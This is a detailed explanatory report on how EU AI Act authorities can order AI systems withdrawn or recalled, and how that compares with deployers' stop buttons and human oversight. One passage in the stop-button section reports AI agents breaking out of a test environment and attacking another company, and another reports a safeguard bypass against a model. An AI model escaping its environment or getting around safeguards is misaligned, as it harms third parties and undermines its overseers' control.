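Article 80 covers providers that rely on the Article 6(3) exemption. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80*, an authority with sufficient reason to consider such a system high-risk must evaluate its classification, even if it does not suspect that the system is dangerous. If the Lyon company had claimed that its program only tidied up CVs when it actually ranked applicants, that false claim would be grounds for an evaluation.

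If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, the provider must bring it into line with all the high-risk rules it has avoided. A company that never prepared for those rules may have no risk management, technical documentation or conformity assessment, and could not produce them properly in 15 working days. That may be why Article 80 sets no maximum period for compliance. The system can stay on sale in the meantime unless the authority also orders sales to stop.

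A provider that misses the deadline faces fines as well as the measures in Article 79. A provider that deliberately misclassified its system to avoid the rules also faces fines. Authorities have to judge the classification partly by the European Commission's guidelines, which its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page presented as a draft open for comment until 23 July 2026. Without a final version, providers and authorities have more room to disagree about borderline cases.

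Article 82 lets an authority act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 82* page, the authority must first evaluate the system under Article 79 and consult the relevant fundamental rights body. The risk can also be to other public interests, which Article 79 leaves out. Suppose the CV program complies with the Act, but a new study finds that it marks down people who describe their work in the style of non-native speakers. The authority could still require the company to remove the risk.

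This is a considerable power over a company that has complied with the Act, and the article is worded cautiously. It refers to "appropriate measures" without mentioning withdrawal or recall. If the operator refuses to act, the article provides no remedy, so the authority would probably turn to its general power under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 to have a product withdrawn or recalled if a risk persists. The Commission reviews each national measure and may propose a different one, but it has no deadline, and the article does not expressly require other countries to follow its decision. The operator must still correct all the affected systems it has supplied in the EU.

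An authority can act under Article 83 without evidence of danger. The European Commission lists seven formal failings: a missing CE marking, a CE marking that breaks the rules, a missing declaration of conformity, an incorrect declaration, a failure to register in the EU database, the lack of a required authorised representative, and unavailable technical documentation. An authority can check most of these from a desk. If the provider ignores a demand to correct the failing, the authority can order even a harmless system off the market, provided that this is a proportionate response.

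These procedures do not always apply to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Under Article 74, the procedures in those laws replace Articles 79 to 83 if they have the same objective and give equivalent protection. An authority might therefore order a hospital scanner with a faulty AI component off the market under medical device law, on that law's timetable.

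### A prohibited app

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that no enforcement actions under the Act had yet emerged, so the text of the law is the best guide to how long an order would take.

Suppose a company in Antwerp runs a website that turns photographs of clothed people into realistic nudes without their consent. The Omnibus added such "nudification" apps to the Article 5 prohibitions. According to its preamble, providers may not supply systems that are intended to make such images, or that foreseeably and reproducibly make them and lack reasonable safeguards. The Antwerp company advertises its website for undressing strangers, so its intention is clear. National authorities are in charge because the company uses another firm's model.

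On Thursday 4 February 2027, when the ban already applies, the Dutch authority tests the app under a cover identity and concludes the same day that it is illegal. In the ordinary procedure, the company has the minimum 10 working days to comment and the full 15 working days to correct. In the urgent procedure, the authority finds a serious risk, prohibits the app at once and gives the company one day to shut it down everywhere in the EU. Counting working days from Monday to Friday and leaving out the day on which each period starts, the dates are:

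| Step | Urgent procedure | Ordinary procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The authority concludes that the app is illegal | 4 February 2027 | 4 February 2027 |
| The company's time to comment ends | Comments after the order | 18 February |
| The authority demands a correction | 4 February | 19 February |
| The company's time to correct ends | 5 February | 12 March |
| The app is off the Dutch market | 4 February | 15 March |
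| The Commission and other countries receive the Article 79 notification | 8 February | 15 March |
| Other countries must act, if nobody objects | From 11 March | From 15 April |
| The Commission must decide, if somebody objects | By 9 April | By 14 May |

The app could therefore leave the Dutch market on the day the authority reaches its conclusion. If the company obeys the urgent demand, the app will be off the market across the EU by 5 February. If it refuses, other countries don't have to act until 11 March at the earliest, unless there is an objection to the ban and the Commission upholds the ban sooner. They could act earlier by opening their own urgent cases, which seems likely for an app that can harm people in every member state at once.

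The urgent dates apply only if the authority can justify the urgency of both the immediate prohibition and the one-day demand. That should not be difficult here, because the preamble to the Omnibus describes such systems as a severe risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, and switching off a website takes minutes. If an app's status under Article 5 were in doubt, the authority would probably need to follow the ordinary procedure.

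### A biased hiring program

In the second case, the company may believe its product is lawful. Suppose the Lyon company launches a fully redesigned version of its CV program in December 2027, after the rules for high-risk hiring systems have begun to apply. Complaints follow, and the French authority opens an evaluation on Monday 10 January 2028. It tests the program with invented CVs, examines the training data and finishes on 4 February, which would be fast for such work. The authority finds that the program breaches the Act's data quality requirements, but does not consider the matter urgent enough to skip the hearing.

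The authority could then allow one working day for the company to disable scoring, or the full 15 working days for a repair.

| Step | One working day to correct | Fifteen working days to correct |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluation opens | 10 January 2028 | 10 January 2028 |
| The authority sends the company its findings | 4 February | 4 February |
| The company's time to comment ends | 18 February | 18 February |
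| The authority demands a correction | 21 February | 21 February |
| The company's time to correct ends | 22 February | 13 March |
| The program is off the French market, and other countries receive the notification | 23 February | 14 March |
| Other countries must act, if nobody objects | From 24 May | From 15 June |
| The Commission must decide, if somebody objects | By 23 August | By 14 September |

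If the company obeys the one-day demand, it has to disable scoring throughout the EU by 22 February. If it resists, the program could leave the French market on 23 February at the earliest and the rest of the EU from 24 May, unless the Commission settles an objection before then. Between February and May, employers in Spain and Poland could then fill thousands of jobs using rankings that the French authority has already found unlawful.

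A serious-incident report could require the French authority to act sooner. If the company reported on 10 January that the program had unlawfully discriminated against applicants, the authority would have to take any measures that a serious risk required by 17 January. That is more than five weeks before the earliest date for a ban under the ordinary procedure. Employers in other countries could still use the program unless the company disabled it for them too or their own authorities intervened.

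## Which AI systems can be ordered off the market today?

As of early December 2026, an authority can use the AI Act to order a system off the market if it breaks one of the Act's prohibitions, or if it breaks the transparency rules and also presents a risk. It cannot yet enforce the detailed requirements for high-risk systems such as hiring tools, because those start in December 2027 and August 2028. Some countries have no authority that could issue an order.

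### The calendar

Article 113 sets the dates from which the Act's provisions apply. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the article from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

| Date | What begins to apply | Effect on orders against AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions in Article 5 | None, because Article 79 did not apply yet |
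| 2 August 2025 | The rules on fines for prohibited practices | None |
| 2 August 2026 | Market surveillance, including Article 79, and the transparency duties in Article 50 | Authorities can act against prohibited systems, and against risky ones that break the transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | Authorities can act against these systems too |
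| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | Breaches of these requirements become grounds for an order |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in products with their own safety laws | The same for these products |

The market surveillance rules are not among the exceptions in Article 113, so they began to apply on the Act's general date, 2 August 2026. The prohibitions had already applied for eighteen months by then, and during that time no authority could use Article 79 to remove a system that broke them.

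The high-risk requirements were also due to start in August 2026. According to the Omnibus's preamble, the European Union postponed them because technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up their authorities. The delay includes the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Articles 80, 82 and 83, which concern such systems, apply to almost no systems for now.

### Prohibited practices

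The European Commission counts nine prohibited practices. The eight older ones are harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases, emotion recognition at work and in education, sorting people by biometric data to infer protected characteristics, and real-time biometric identification by police in public places. Most of these prohibitions have conditions or exceptions.

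An authority could act now against software that shows a manager which call-centre workers sound bored. The Act bans both selling this software and using it at work, so the authority could order a withdrawal and a recall. The prohibition on real-time identification by police covers only use, so an authority would naturally order the police force to stop using the system. Its maker could still sell it for lawful purposes.

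The ninth prohibition clearly covers a website that advertises undressing strangers, like the Antwerp company's. Whether it covers a general image generator is harder to decide and depends mainly on the generator's safeguards. These can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

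The provider of a general-purpose generator could usually comply by improving its filters, so a withdrawal would make sense mainly if the provider refused or the filters kept failing. A business that uses a poorly protected generator for other purposes, such as a fashion retailer making shoe advertisements, does not break the ban itself, but it would lose the tool in a recall.

Authorities don't yet have final guidance on where to draw these lines. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

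### Missing labels

Since August 2026, chatbots have had to identify themselves as automated, deepfakes have needed a label, and AI-generated content has had to carry a machine-readable mark (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Providers of generative systems that were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

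A missing label will rarely lead to a withdrawal, because the system must also present a risk and the provider can usually add the label within the time allowed. An authority would have a stronger case against a chatbot that poses as a human doctor and tells patients to stop taking their medicine, because it breaks the transparency rules and puts people's health at risk. The authority could order it off the market if the provider did not correct it.

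### Risky systems with no duties yet

Suppose the French authority had tested the Lyon company's CV program in December 2026 and found that it marked down women who had taken time off to raise children. The program would have endangered a fundamental right and Article 79 would have applied, but the data quality requirements it failed do not apply until December 2027.

On a strict reading, the authority cannot order anything under Article 79, because it must first find that the system does not comply with the Act, and a system cannot breach a requirement that does not apply yet.

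Article 79 can also be read more broadly. It refers to requirements "laid down in this Regulation", and the high-risk requirements have been in the text since 2024. It also covers AI systems that present a risk, whatever their category, and recital 156 supports this reading. The authority could then test the CV program against the high-risk requirements before they apply and order the company to meet them now.

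No court has ruled on the question, but the strict reading is more convincing. The broader reading would let authorities enforce duties that lawmakers had just postponed, partly because companies lacked the standards they needed to comply. It is also hard to reconcile with Article 111, which exempts many older systems from those duties even after they start. Under the broader reading, an authority could ban the CV program in 2026 for breaching requirements that might never apply to it.

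Authorities may have another route through Article 16 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, which requires them to act against a product that is liable to compromise the health or safety of users, even if it breaks no specific rule. A mental-health chatbot that encouraged users to harm themselves would fit that description. A provider could object that Article 79 of the AI Act is the specific rule for risky AI systems and takes priority over the older regulation, but recital 156 of the Act supports the authority's position.

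The CV program fits Article 16 less well because it harms applicants rather than users and threatens their rights rather than their health. The French authority would have to either argue that the bias is a serious risk, which is an untested argument, or leave the case to the bodies that enforce equality and data protection law.

### Other product laws

Other EU laws can already remove some AI products, mostly where physical safety is at stake.

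The General Product Safety Regulation has applied to consumer products since December 2024 and lets authorities order withdrawals and recalls. It requires them to consider a product's learning and predictive functions when judging its safety. The AI Act's preamble describes the regulation as a safety net for AI in products that are not high-risk. If a home robot learned to move in a way that injured people, an authority could order its recall without waiting for the AI Act. It is less clear how far the regulation covers software sold without a device.

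Medical device law treats diagnostic software as a device in its own right. If a program for reading scans keeps missing tumours, the medical device authority can require the manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall it. The AI Act's requirements for such software will also apply from August 2028, but some may never apply in full. The Omnibus requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where equivalent duties in other product laws can replace the AI Act's duties.

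Authorities can order machinery off the market under the Machinery Directive, which a new regulation will replace in January 2027. The Omnibus took machinery out of the AI Act's main regime for high-risk products, so even after 2028 authorities will use machinery law to order the removal of a factory robot with a dangerous AI safety component.

None of these laws covers the CV program, which is not a consumer product, a medical device or a machine.

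### Systems already on the market

Article 111 exempts most older systems from the high-risk rules even after the deadlines. The Omnibus's preamble applies this exemption to each type and model rather than to each copy. So if the Lyon company lawfully sells one copy of its program on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version to new customers for years without meeting the requirements. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline.

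The exemption ends if the system's design changes significantly after the deadline. The provider must then comply with the Act in full, including the conformity assessment. Article 111 does not define a significant change, but recital 177 treats it as equivalent to a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. This definition is awkward for older systems because they never had a conformity assessment under the Act.

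Replacing the CV program's ranking method with a large language model would almost certainly be a significant change, and redesigning its menus would not. Retraining the existing method on newer data is harder to classify. If retraining counted as a significant change, a company that retrained its program to remove a bias would lose the exemption, which would discourage it from fixing the bias.

The scope of the exemption is also unclear. Under Article 111, "this Regulation" applies to older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly. Read literally, this exempts them from the transparency duties and Article 79 as well as the high-risk requirements. The provider of an old recruitment chatbot would then not have to ensure that applicants are told it is a machine, while the provider of a shop's chatbot would. The preamble discusses conformity assessment and certification,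 which suggests that lawmakers mainly had the high-risk requirements in mind, and an authority would probably rely on that.

Article 111 does not exempt older systems from the prohibitions, so an undressing app launched in 2023 has been illegal since 2 December 2026.

### Countries without an authority

Every member state had to designate its authorities by 2 August 2025, and most missed the deadline. In April 2026, the European Commission's official list of national contact points, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, still included only eight, three of them awaiting a final decision. In June, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, found that nine countries had designated both the authority that checks AI systems and the one that oversees testing bodies.

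In the latest count confirmed by the Commission, from November 2026, six countries (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia) had chosen no authority and ten others had made only a preliminary decision, according to mitk.am's Armenian news report *ԵՄ երկրները դեռևս չեն կարողանում համաձայնության գալ արհեստական բանականության հարցում* (2026). By 2 December, only Austria, Belgium and Croatia had no authority and eleven appointments were temporary, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report.

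| Date in 2026 | Source | Final | Partial or provisional | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | European Commission (contact points) | 5 | 3 | 19 not listed |
| 17 June | Future of Life Institute (both kinds of authority) | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| 9 November | Commission, reported by mitk.am | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 December | Politico, reported by UA.News | 13 | 11 | 3 |

The November and December figures for final appointments come from subtracting the other categories from the 27 member states. The four counts don't measure exactly the same thing, but they suggest that about half the member states now have a permanent authority.

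An authority also needs powers under national law. Belgium has chosen its telecoms regulator for the central role and set money aside, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*. But the regulator cannot take on the role until parliament passes a draft law, and no date has been set for the vote. A company that received an order from a temporary authority elsewhere would have good reason to check whether national law gave that authority the power to issue it.

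A missing authority matters most when a company refuses to cooperate. If the Antwerp company ignored a Dutch ban, the Dutch authority would have no Belgian counterpart to ask for help. Even after the ban became binding across the EU, Belgium would have nobody with clear powers to enforce it. The gap does not affect systems that the AI Office supervises, because the Office's powers do not depend on national appointments.

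The Commission can take a member state to court for failing to designate an authority. It has sent letters to national governments, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, has asked it to start formal proceedings.

### The record so far

No withdrawal or recall order under the Act was publicly known by 2 December 2026, four months after Article 79 began to apply. The Commission's announcements and the press reports on the new ban mention no such order and no national investigation of an AI system, though a small national case could be missing from these sources.

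The AI Office's first known use of its investigatory powers concerned general-purpose models rather than AI systems. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that the Office sent formal requests for information to model providers on 29 August.

People can now complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that complainants must identify themselves, but employees and contractors can use a separate anonymous channel. The AI Office can pass a complaint to a national authority, which helps only if the country has one. None of these sources gives the number of complaints.

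The Commission also says that people can enforce the new ban directly in court. The Act gives them no right to sue, so they would probably have to rely on national law. The Omnibus's preamble expressly preserves national remedies for violations of a person's privacy, dignity or rights over their image.

On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, cited by UA.News. One day is too short to judge enforcement, because an authority must test a website before issuing even an urgent order. But the EU published the ban in July, so an authority could have gathered evidence before it took effect in December and acted on the first day.

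The Commission did act that day, but under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. It had used the same law in January 2026 to investigate X after users made sexualised images with its chatbot Grok. The Commission could not have used the AI Act then, because neither Article 79 nor the ban applied yet.

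Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year of enforcement. He bases this on how regulators began enforcing the EU's data protection and cybersecurity laws. The first year ends in August 2027, before the high-risk requirements begin, so early orders against AI systems are likely to concern prohibited practices and missing labels.

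## How does a regulator's order differ from a stop button?

A stop button lets someone at a hospital or an employer halt that organisation's use of an AI system within seconds. An authority's order can take the system away from every organisation that has it, but the authority needs legal grounds and usually has to hear from the company first.

### What the stop function must do

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular case. Under Article 14(4)(e), they must also be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. For example, an overseer could override one applicant's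 low score, or use the stop function to halt the scoring altogether.

The stop-button requirement is looser than its name suggests. Providers have to give overseers this ability only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the "similar procedure" allowed in place of a button could be written steps for shutting the program down. Because overseers must be able to "intervene" or "interrupt", a provider might even argue that a way to change the settings is enough. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, takes a stricter view. Its non-binding guide on human oversight calls for a mechanism for immediate deactivation, whatever the system's level of autonomy.

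Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so an ordinary customer-service chatbot needs no stop function.

The halt must leave the system "in a safe state", which Article 14 does not define. The phrase most naturally means that stopping creates no new danger, and that depends on what the system does. The Lyon company's CV program can stop scoring because recruiters can read the applications themselves, but a system that controls an insulin pump cannot simply cut off the patient's supply. Perez similarly distinguishes an escalator, which anyone can stop with one press, from a process plant, which needs a sequenced shutdown. Even an escalator can injure riders if it stops without warning.

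The safe state depends partly on arrangements outside the software. AESIA pairs deactivation with a business continuity plan so that the work the system supported can continue. For example, a hospital that switches off its triage program needs nurses who can sort patients without it.

The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or both. The provider would supply the stop button, and the deployer would decide who may press it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of the oversight duty, notes that deployers must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. The Act gives no such control to the patients or job applicants the system assesses.

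### What the draft standard adds

Technical standards will settle much of what Article 14 leaves open. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asked the standards bodies CEN and Cenelec to cover every element of the article by 31 August 2025. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

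The standards bodies missed the deadline. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published the draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October.

No clause heading in the draft mentions a stop button. The closest is "Safe state transition", which follows separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing output. Other clauses are headed "Reaction timeframe" and "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so the drafters evidently expect that with some systems nobody could react in time.

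The draft also divides oversight into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. A stop function is least useful under retrospective review, because the overseer sees an output only after it has taken effect and can prevent only later errors.

BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British page for the same draft, describes the draft as not specific to any sector, so the provider of a triage program would probably have to work out for itself what a safe halt means in an emergency department.

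### The two routes compared

| | Stop button | Authority's order |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A person whom the deployer has put in charge of oversight | A national market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for the systems it supervises |
| Trigger | The overseer's own judgement | Usually a finding that the system breaches the Act; for some high-risk systems, a finding of risk is enough |
| Speed | Seconds, or as long as a safe halt takes | The same day in an urgent case; otherwise weeks, after an evaluation with no deadline |
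| Copies affected | Those the deployer controls, perhaps only one ward's | All those on the national market, and often all those in the EU |
| Duration | Until the deployer restarts the system | Until the authority lifts the measure |
| Legal safeguards | None required before the halt | Reasons, proportionality and a hearing, which may follow an urgent order; other countries can object to a national ban |
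| Who can restart it | The deployer | The provider and deployers, once the authority accepts the correction or lifts the measure |

The difference in safeguards makes sense because a mistaken order can do more harm than a mistaken stop. If an overseer mistakenly stops a working system, one department works by hand for an afternoon. After a mistaken order, the provider can lose its whole market, and hundreds of customers can lose a tool that worked.

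A stop made with the button is easy to undo. Article 14 sets no conditions for restarting, so a manager could switch a faulty program back on the next morning without a repair. Article 26 would require the hospital to suspend use again if it had reason to consider that the program might present a risk, but someone there would have to apply that rule against the manager's wishes.

Perez's study of reported AI incidents suggests that institutions stop harmful systems more often than built-in cut-offs do. Of the 241 incidents in which the system was stopped, built-in technical cut-offs accounted for 32, administrative or executive orders for 58, and private decisions, such as a company withdrawing its product, for 76. Courts and infrastructure companies accounted for the rest. The figures probably understate how often cut-offs work, because an operator who stops a system before it does harm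 may leave no incident to report.

### A triage program that under-rates one group

Suppose that in 2029 sixty hospitals across the EU use a program that ranks emergency patients by urgency, a high-risk use under Annex III of the Act. After an update, the program starts ranking older women with heart attacks too low, because they often report nausea or breathlessness without chest pain.

A nurse in Porto sees the program rate one such patient as non-urgent. She can override the rating and move the patient up the queue, which solves the problem for that patient. When the program gives another such patient the same rating two weeks later, she suspects a pattern and presses the stop button.

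When staff press the stop button, the ward goes back to sorting patients by hand. Staff also have to reassess everyone already in the waiting room, because stopping the program does not change its earlier ratings. The halt is safe if the ward has enough nurses and they have practised manual triage. The button works at once, and nobody has to prove that the program is at fault. But the other 59 hospitals keep using the program, and other wards in the same hospital may too if the button controls only one ward's copy.

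The hospital must also inform the provider or distributor and the Portuguese authority. If the authority finds a breach of the Act and a serious risk, it can prohibit the faulty version in Portugal the same day and require the company to correct it. The company must then correct it for every hospital in the EU, including one in Kraków where nobody has noticed a problem. If the earlier version was sound, restoring it may be the quickest correction, and the hospitals would keep a working tool.

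An order can do more damage than the button if the authority plans it badly. The nurse in Porto knows how many colleagues are on shift, but an authority does not know how many staff are working at each of sixty hospitals. If the program shut down everywhere at two in the morning, staff in a small emergency department might sort patients more slowly and less accurately than the faulty program did. The authority should therefore give hospitals a few hours to prepare unless the danger is too great to wait. If the program is also a medical device, the authority might have to act under medical device law instead.

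### Where the routes meet

If a hospital stops a triage program on one ward, its report may give the authority the "sufficient reason" it needs to open an evaluation, which can lead to an order. The lack of a safe stop function can also lead to an order. Once Article 14 applies, a triage program that nobody can halt safely may breach the Act, and the authority can require the provider to add the function or withdraw the program.

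The fastest way for a provider to carry out a recall is to switch the system off remotely. Article 14 requires a control for the people who oversee the system in use, but it does not expressly require that the provider be able to shut the system down remotely, for example when copies run on a hospital's own servers. An authority may therefore order a recall that the provider cannot carry out by itself.

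The deployers' stop buttons can partly fill this gap. An authority can also require the hospitals to take a program out of service, and each could start by pressing its stop button. The program would stay off everywhere only as long as every hospital complied.

Article 14 requires the overseer's stop function to bring the system to a safe state, but it does not extend this requirement to a shutdown that the provider triggers remotely. A provider could therefore obey a regulator's order by cancelling every licence key at once, and leave a hospital ward without its triage system in the middle of a shift.

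How precisely a company can switch off its system also matters. Perez describes how, on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A method of bypassing its safeguards had prompted the order. After training a filter to block that method, the company restored access in stages, ending on 1 July. This was a US export-control measure and concerned models rather than AI systems, but an order under the AI Act could have the same effect. If the triage company could not switch off its program in Portugal alone, a Portuguese ban could remove it from every country on the first day.

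Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) at each point where it can be halted. If EU law extended such a duty to providers of high-risk systems, authorities could rely on that ability when ordering a recall.

### Faults that nobody notices

Neither route works until somebody recognises that something is wrong. The nurse in Porto was fortunate to see two similar errors so close together. Suppose each hospital treats two older women with heart attacks a month, and the update raises the share of these patients whom the program under-rates from one in ten to one in four. A typical hospital would go from one such error every five months to one every two months, which staff could easily put down to chance. Across all sixty hospitals, the monthly total would rise from 12 to 30. Anyone who saw the combined figures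 would notice the change quickly, but no single ward has them, though the provider might if its monitoring works.

Sometimes the overseer never learns whether the system was right. A recruiter who rejects an applicant on the advice of a CV-screening program won't find out how well that person would have done the job. Some systems act too fast for anyone to judge each decision.

AI agents can also do harm without their overseers knowing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Perez recounts, Hugging Face stopped the attack before it knew who was behind it, and OpenAI took another four days to discover that its own agents were responsible.

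Recognizing a problem may not be enough to get a system stopped either. American courts used a program called COMPAS for years to predict reoffending, although critics had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew. No one halted it, including the courts that heard challenges. Of the 972 incidents in which no stop occurred, Perez classed 340 as cases where somebody could have used an available stop but did not. That number is uncertain because the two language models that coded the incidents agreed on whether a stop was feasible only about 60 percent of the time.

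### What experiments found about human overseers

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, makes faults harder to notice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Participants made an identification, received AI advice and could then change their answer. When the advice was wrong and contradicted their first answer, the public followed it in 9.0 percent of cases and the cadets in 3.9 percent.

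These rates are fairly low, possibly because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. Nurses who see the program's rating before they assess the patient don't have that protection. The experiment also measured only whether people followed wrong advice, not whether they overlooked a problem the machine failed to flag.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI. Nurses will probably override fewer triage ratings if they have to fill in a form each time.

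Medical training does not remove automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues, in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure does not show whether the clinicians did better or worse overall with the AI, because it is a share of their errors only.

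*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

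People may defer to bad advice from any source. The same paper cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice reduced accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. But a faulty program can give the same bad advice in sixty hospitals, while a colleague's bad advice usually affects only one.

These experiments tested individual judgements with a known right answer. Deciding to press a stop button is probably harder, because an overseer has to notice that a system has become worse over weeks, without anyone checking which answers are right.

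### Can anyone test the overseers?

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. The German technology association VDE summarises this as preventing automation bias. That is a stronger requirement, because a nurse who knows about the bias can still follow a wrong rating on a busy night.

An inspector can compare technical documents with a checklist, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional methods cannot easily assess whether human oversight is effective. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) adds that no objective measure of "safe enough" exists, and that the result depends on the technology, the person and the setting together.

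*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) suggested that the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement for bias in practice, but doubted that lawmakers or standards bodies would impose the cost on all high-risk systems. The 2026 draft standard has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias", so its drafters have at least taken up the idea.

AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system is set to give some wrong answers in a test environment. In its insulin example, the system proposes an inappropriate dose, and the doctor has to spot the mistake and enter the right one. A hospital could test its triage nurses the same way, using invented patients whose heart attacks the program rates as less urgent than they are. But staff who know they are being tested are probably more alert than usual, and the designers can include only the errors they have thought of.

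An authority is less exposed to automation bias because it can run its own tests and compare the program's ratings with what later happened to patients. But it needs a reason to investigate, and that reason often comes from the hospitals, whose staff may have missed the fault.

### Which rules apply earlier?

The objection is weaker against the parts of the Act that apply whether or not a system is faulty. Article 5, for example, prohibits software that detects boredom in call-centre workers, even if it is always right. An authority still has to discover that someone is selling the software, but nobody has to find an error in its output.

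High-risk systems must also pass a conformity assessment before sale. A careful provider would compare the triage program's errors by age and sex, and could find a bias before any hospital bought the program. This protection depends on how well the provider tests, and it may miss a fault introduced by a later update. The provider has to repeat the assessment only if the update counts as a substantial modification.

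Under Article 82, an authority can act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act, even before the system has harmed anyone. But as the European Commission's page shows, the authority must first find that the system presents a risk, so it has to know which systems to examine.

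## Can a general-purpose model, or a chatbot built on one, be withdrawn?

A public authority can order a chatbot off the market like any other AI system. The AI Office issues the order if the same company made both the chatbot and its underlying model; otherwise, a national authority normally does. The power over the model itself is less clear. Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" that a provider withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but the Act does not define withdrawal or recall for models or make clear what the Commission must establish first.

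Suppose a company in Helsinki trains a large language model and runs its own chatbot on it. It also rents the model to other firms, including one in Vienna that built a chatbot for online pharmacies. If the Helsinki chatbot poses as a human doctor, the cause is probably how the company set it up, which the company can correct without changing the model. But if the model explains how to make a nerve agent to anyone who asks, both chatbots may do the same, and taking one off the market leaves the other running.

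The Helsinki company would have duties for the model even if it never rented it out. A provider that builds its model into its own product and sells that product normally places the model on the market too, according to the European Commission's March 2025 questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*.

### A chatbot from the company that made the model

The AI Office has exclusive competence over the Helsinki chatbot because its provider also developed the model. The same applies if one company in a group develops the model and another builds the chatbot, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 75* page. The Helsinki company therefore could not move its chatbot to national supervision by having a subsidiary build it. The AI Office's exclusive competence took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence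 authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

National authorities still supervise some systems even where one company made both the model and the system. These exceptions cover critical infrastructure, products with their own EU safety laws, systems for the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. If a bank trained its own model and built a credit-scoring tool on it, its financial supervisor would therefore still oversee the tool. Under Article 75, none of these exceptions applies to AI in very large online platforms and search engines, which the AI Office supervises regardless of who made the model.

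The Office can withdraw or recall the systems it supervises. Article 75(1d) requires it to notify a country's authority before it decides to prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall a system on that country's market. The power comes from Article 75a, which the Omnibus added. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, the Office has all the powers that the Act's enforcement section gives market surveillance authorities, and those in Articles 14(4) and 16(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. The European Union confirms in the Omnibus's preamble that the Office may rely on Article 16(3), whose list of corrective actions includes withdrawal and recall.

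For now, the Office needs the same grounds as a national authority. A chatbot that poses as a human doctor and gives dangerous advice would provide those grounds.

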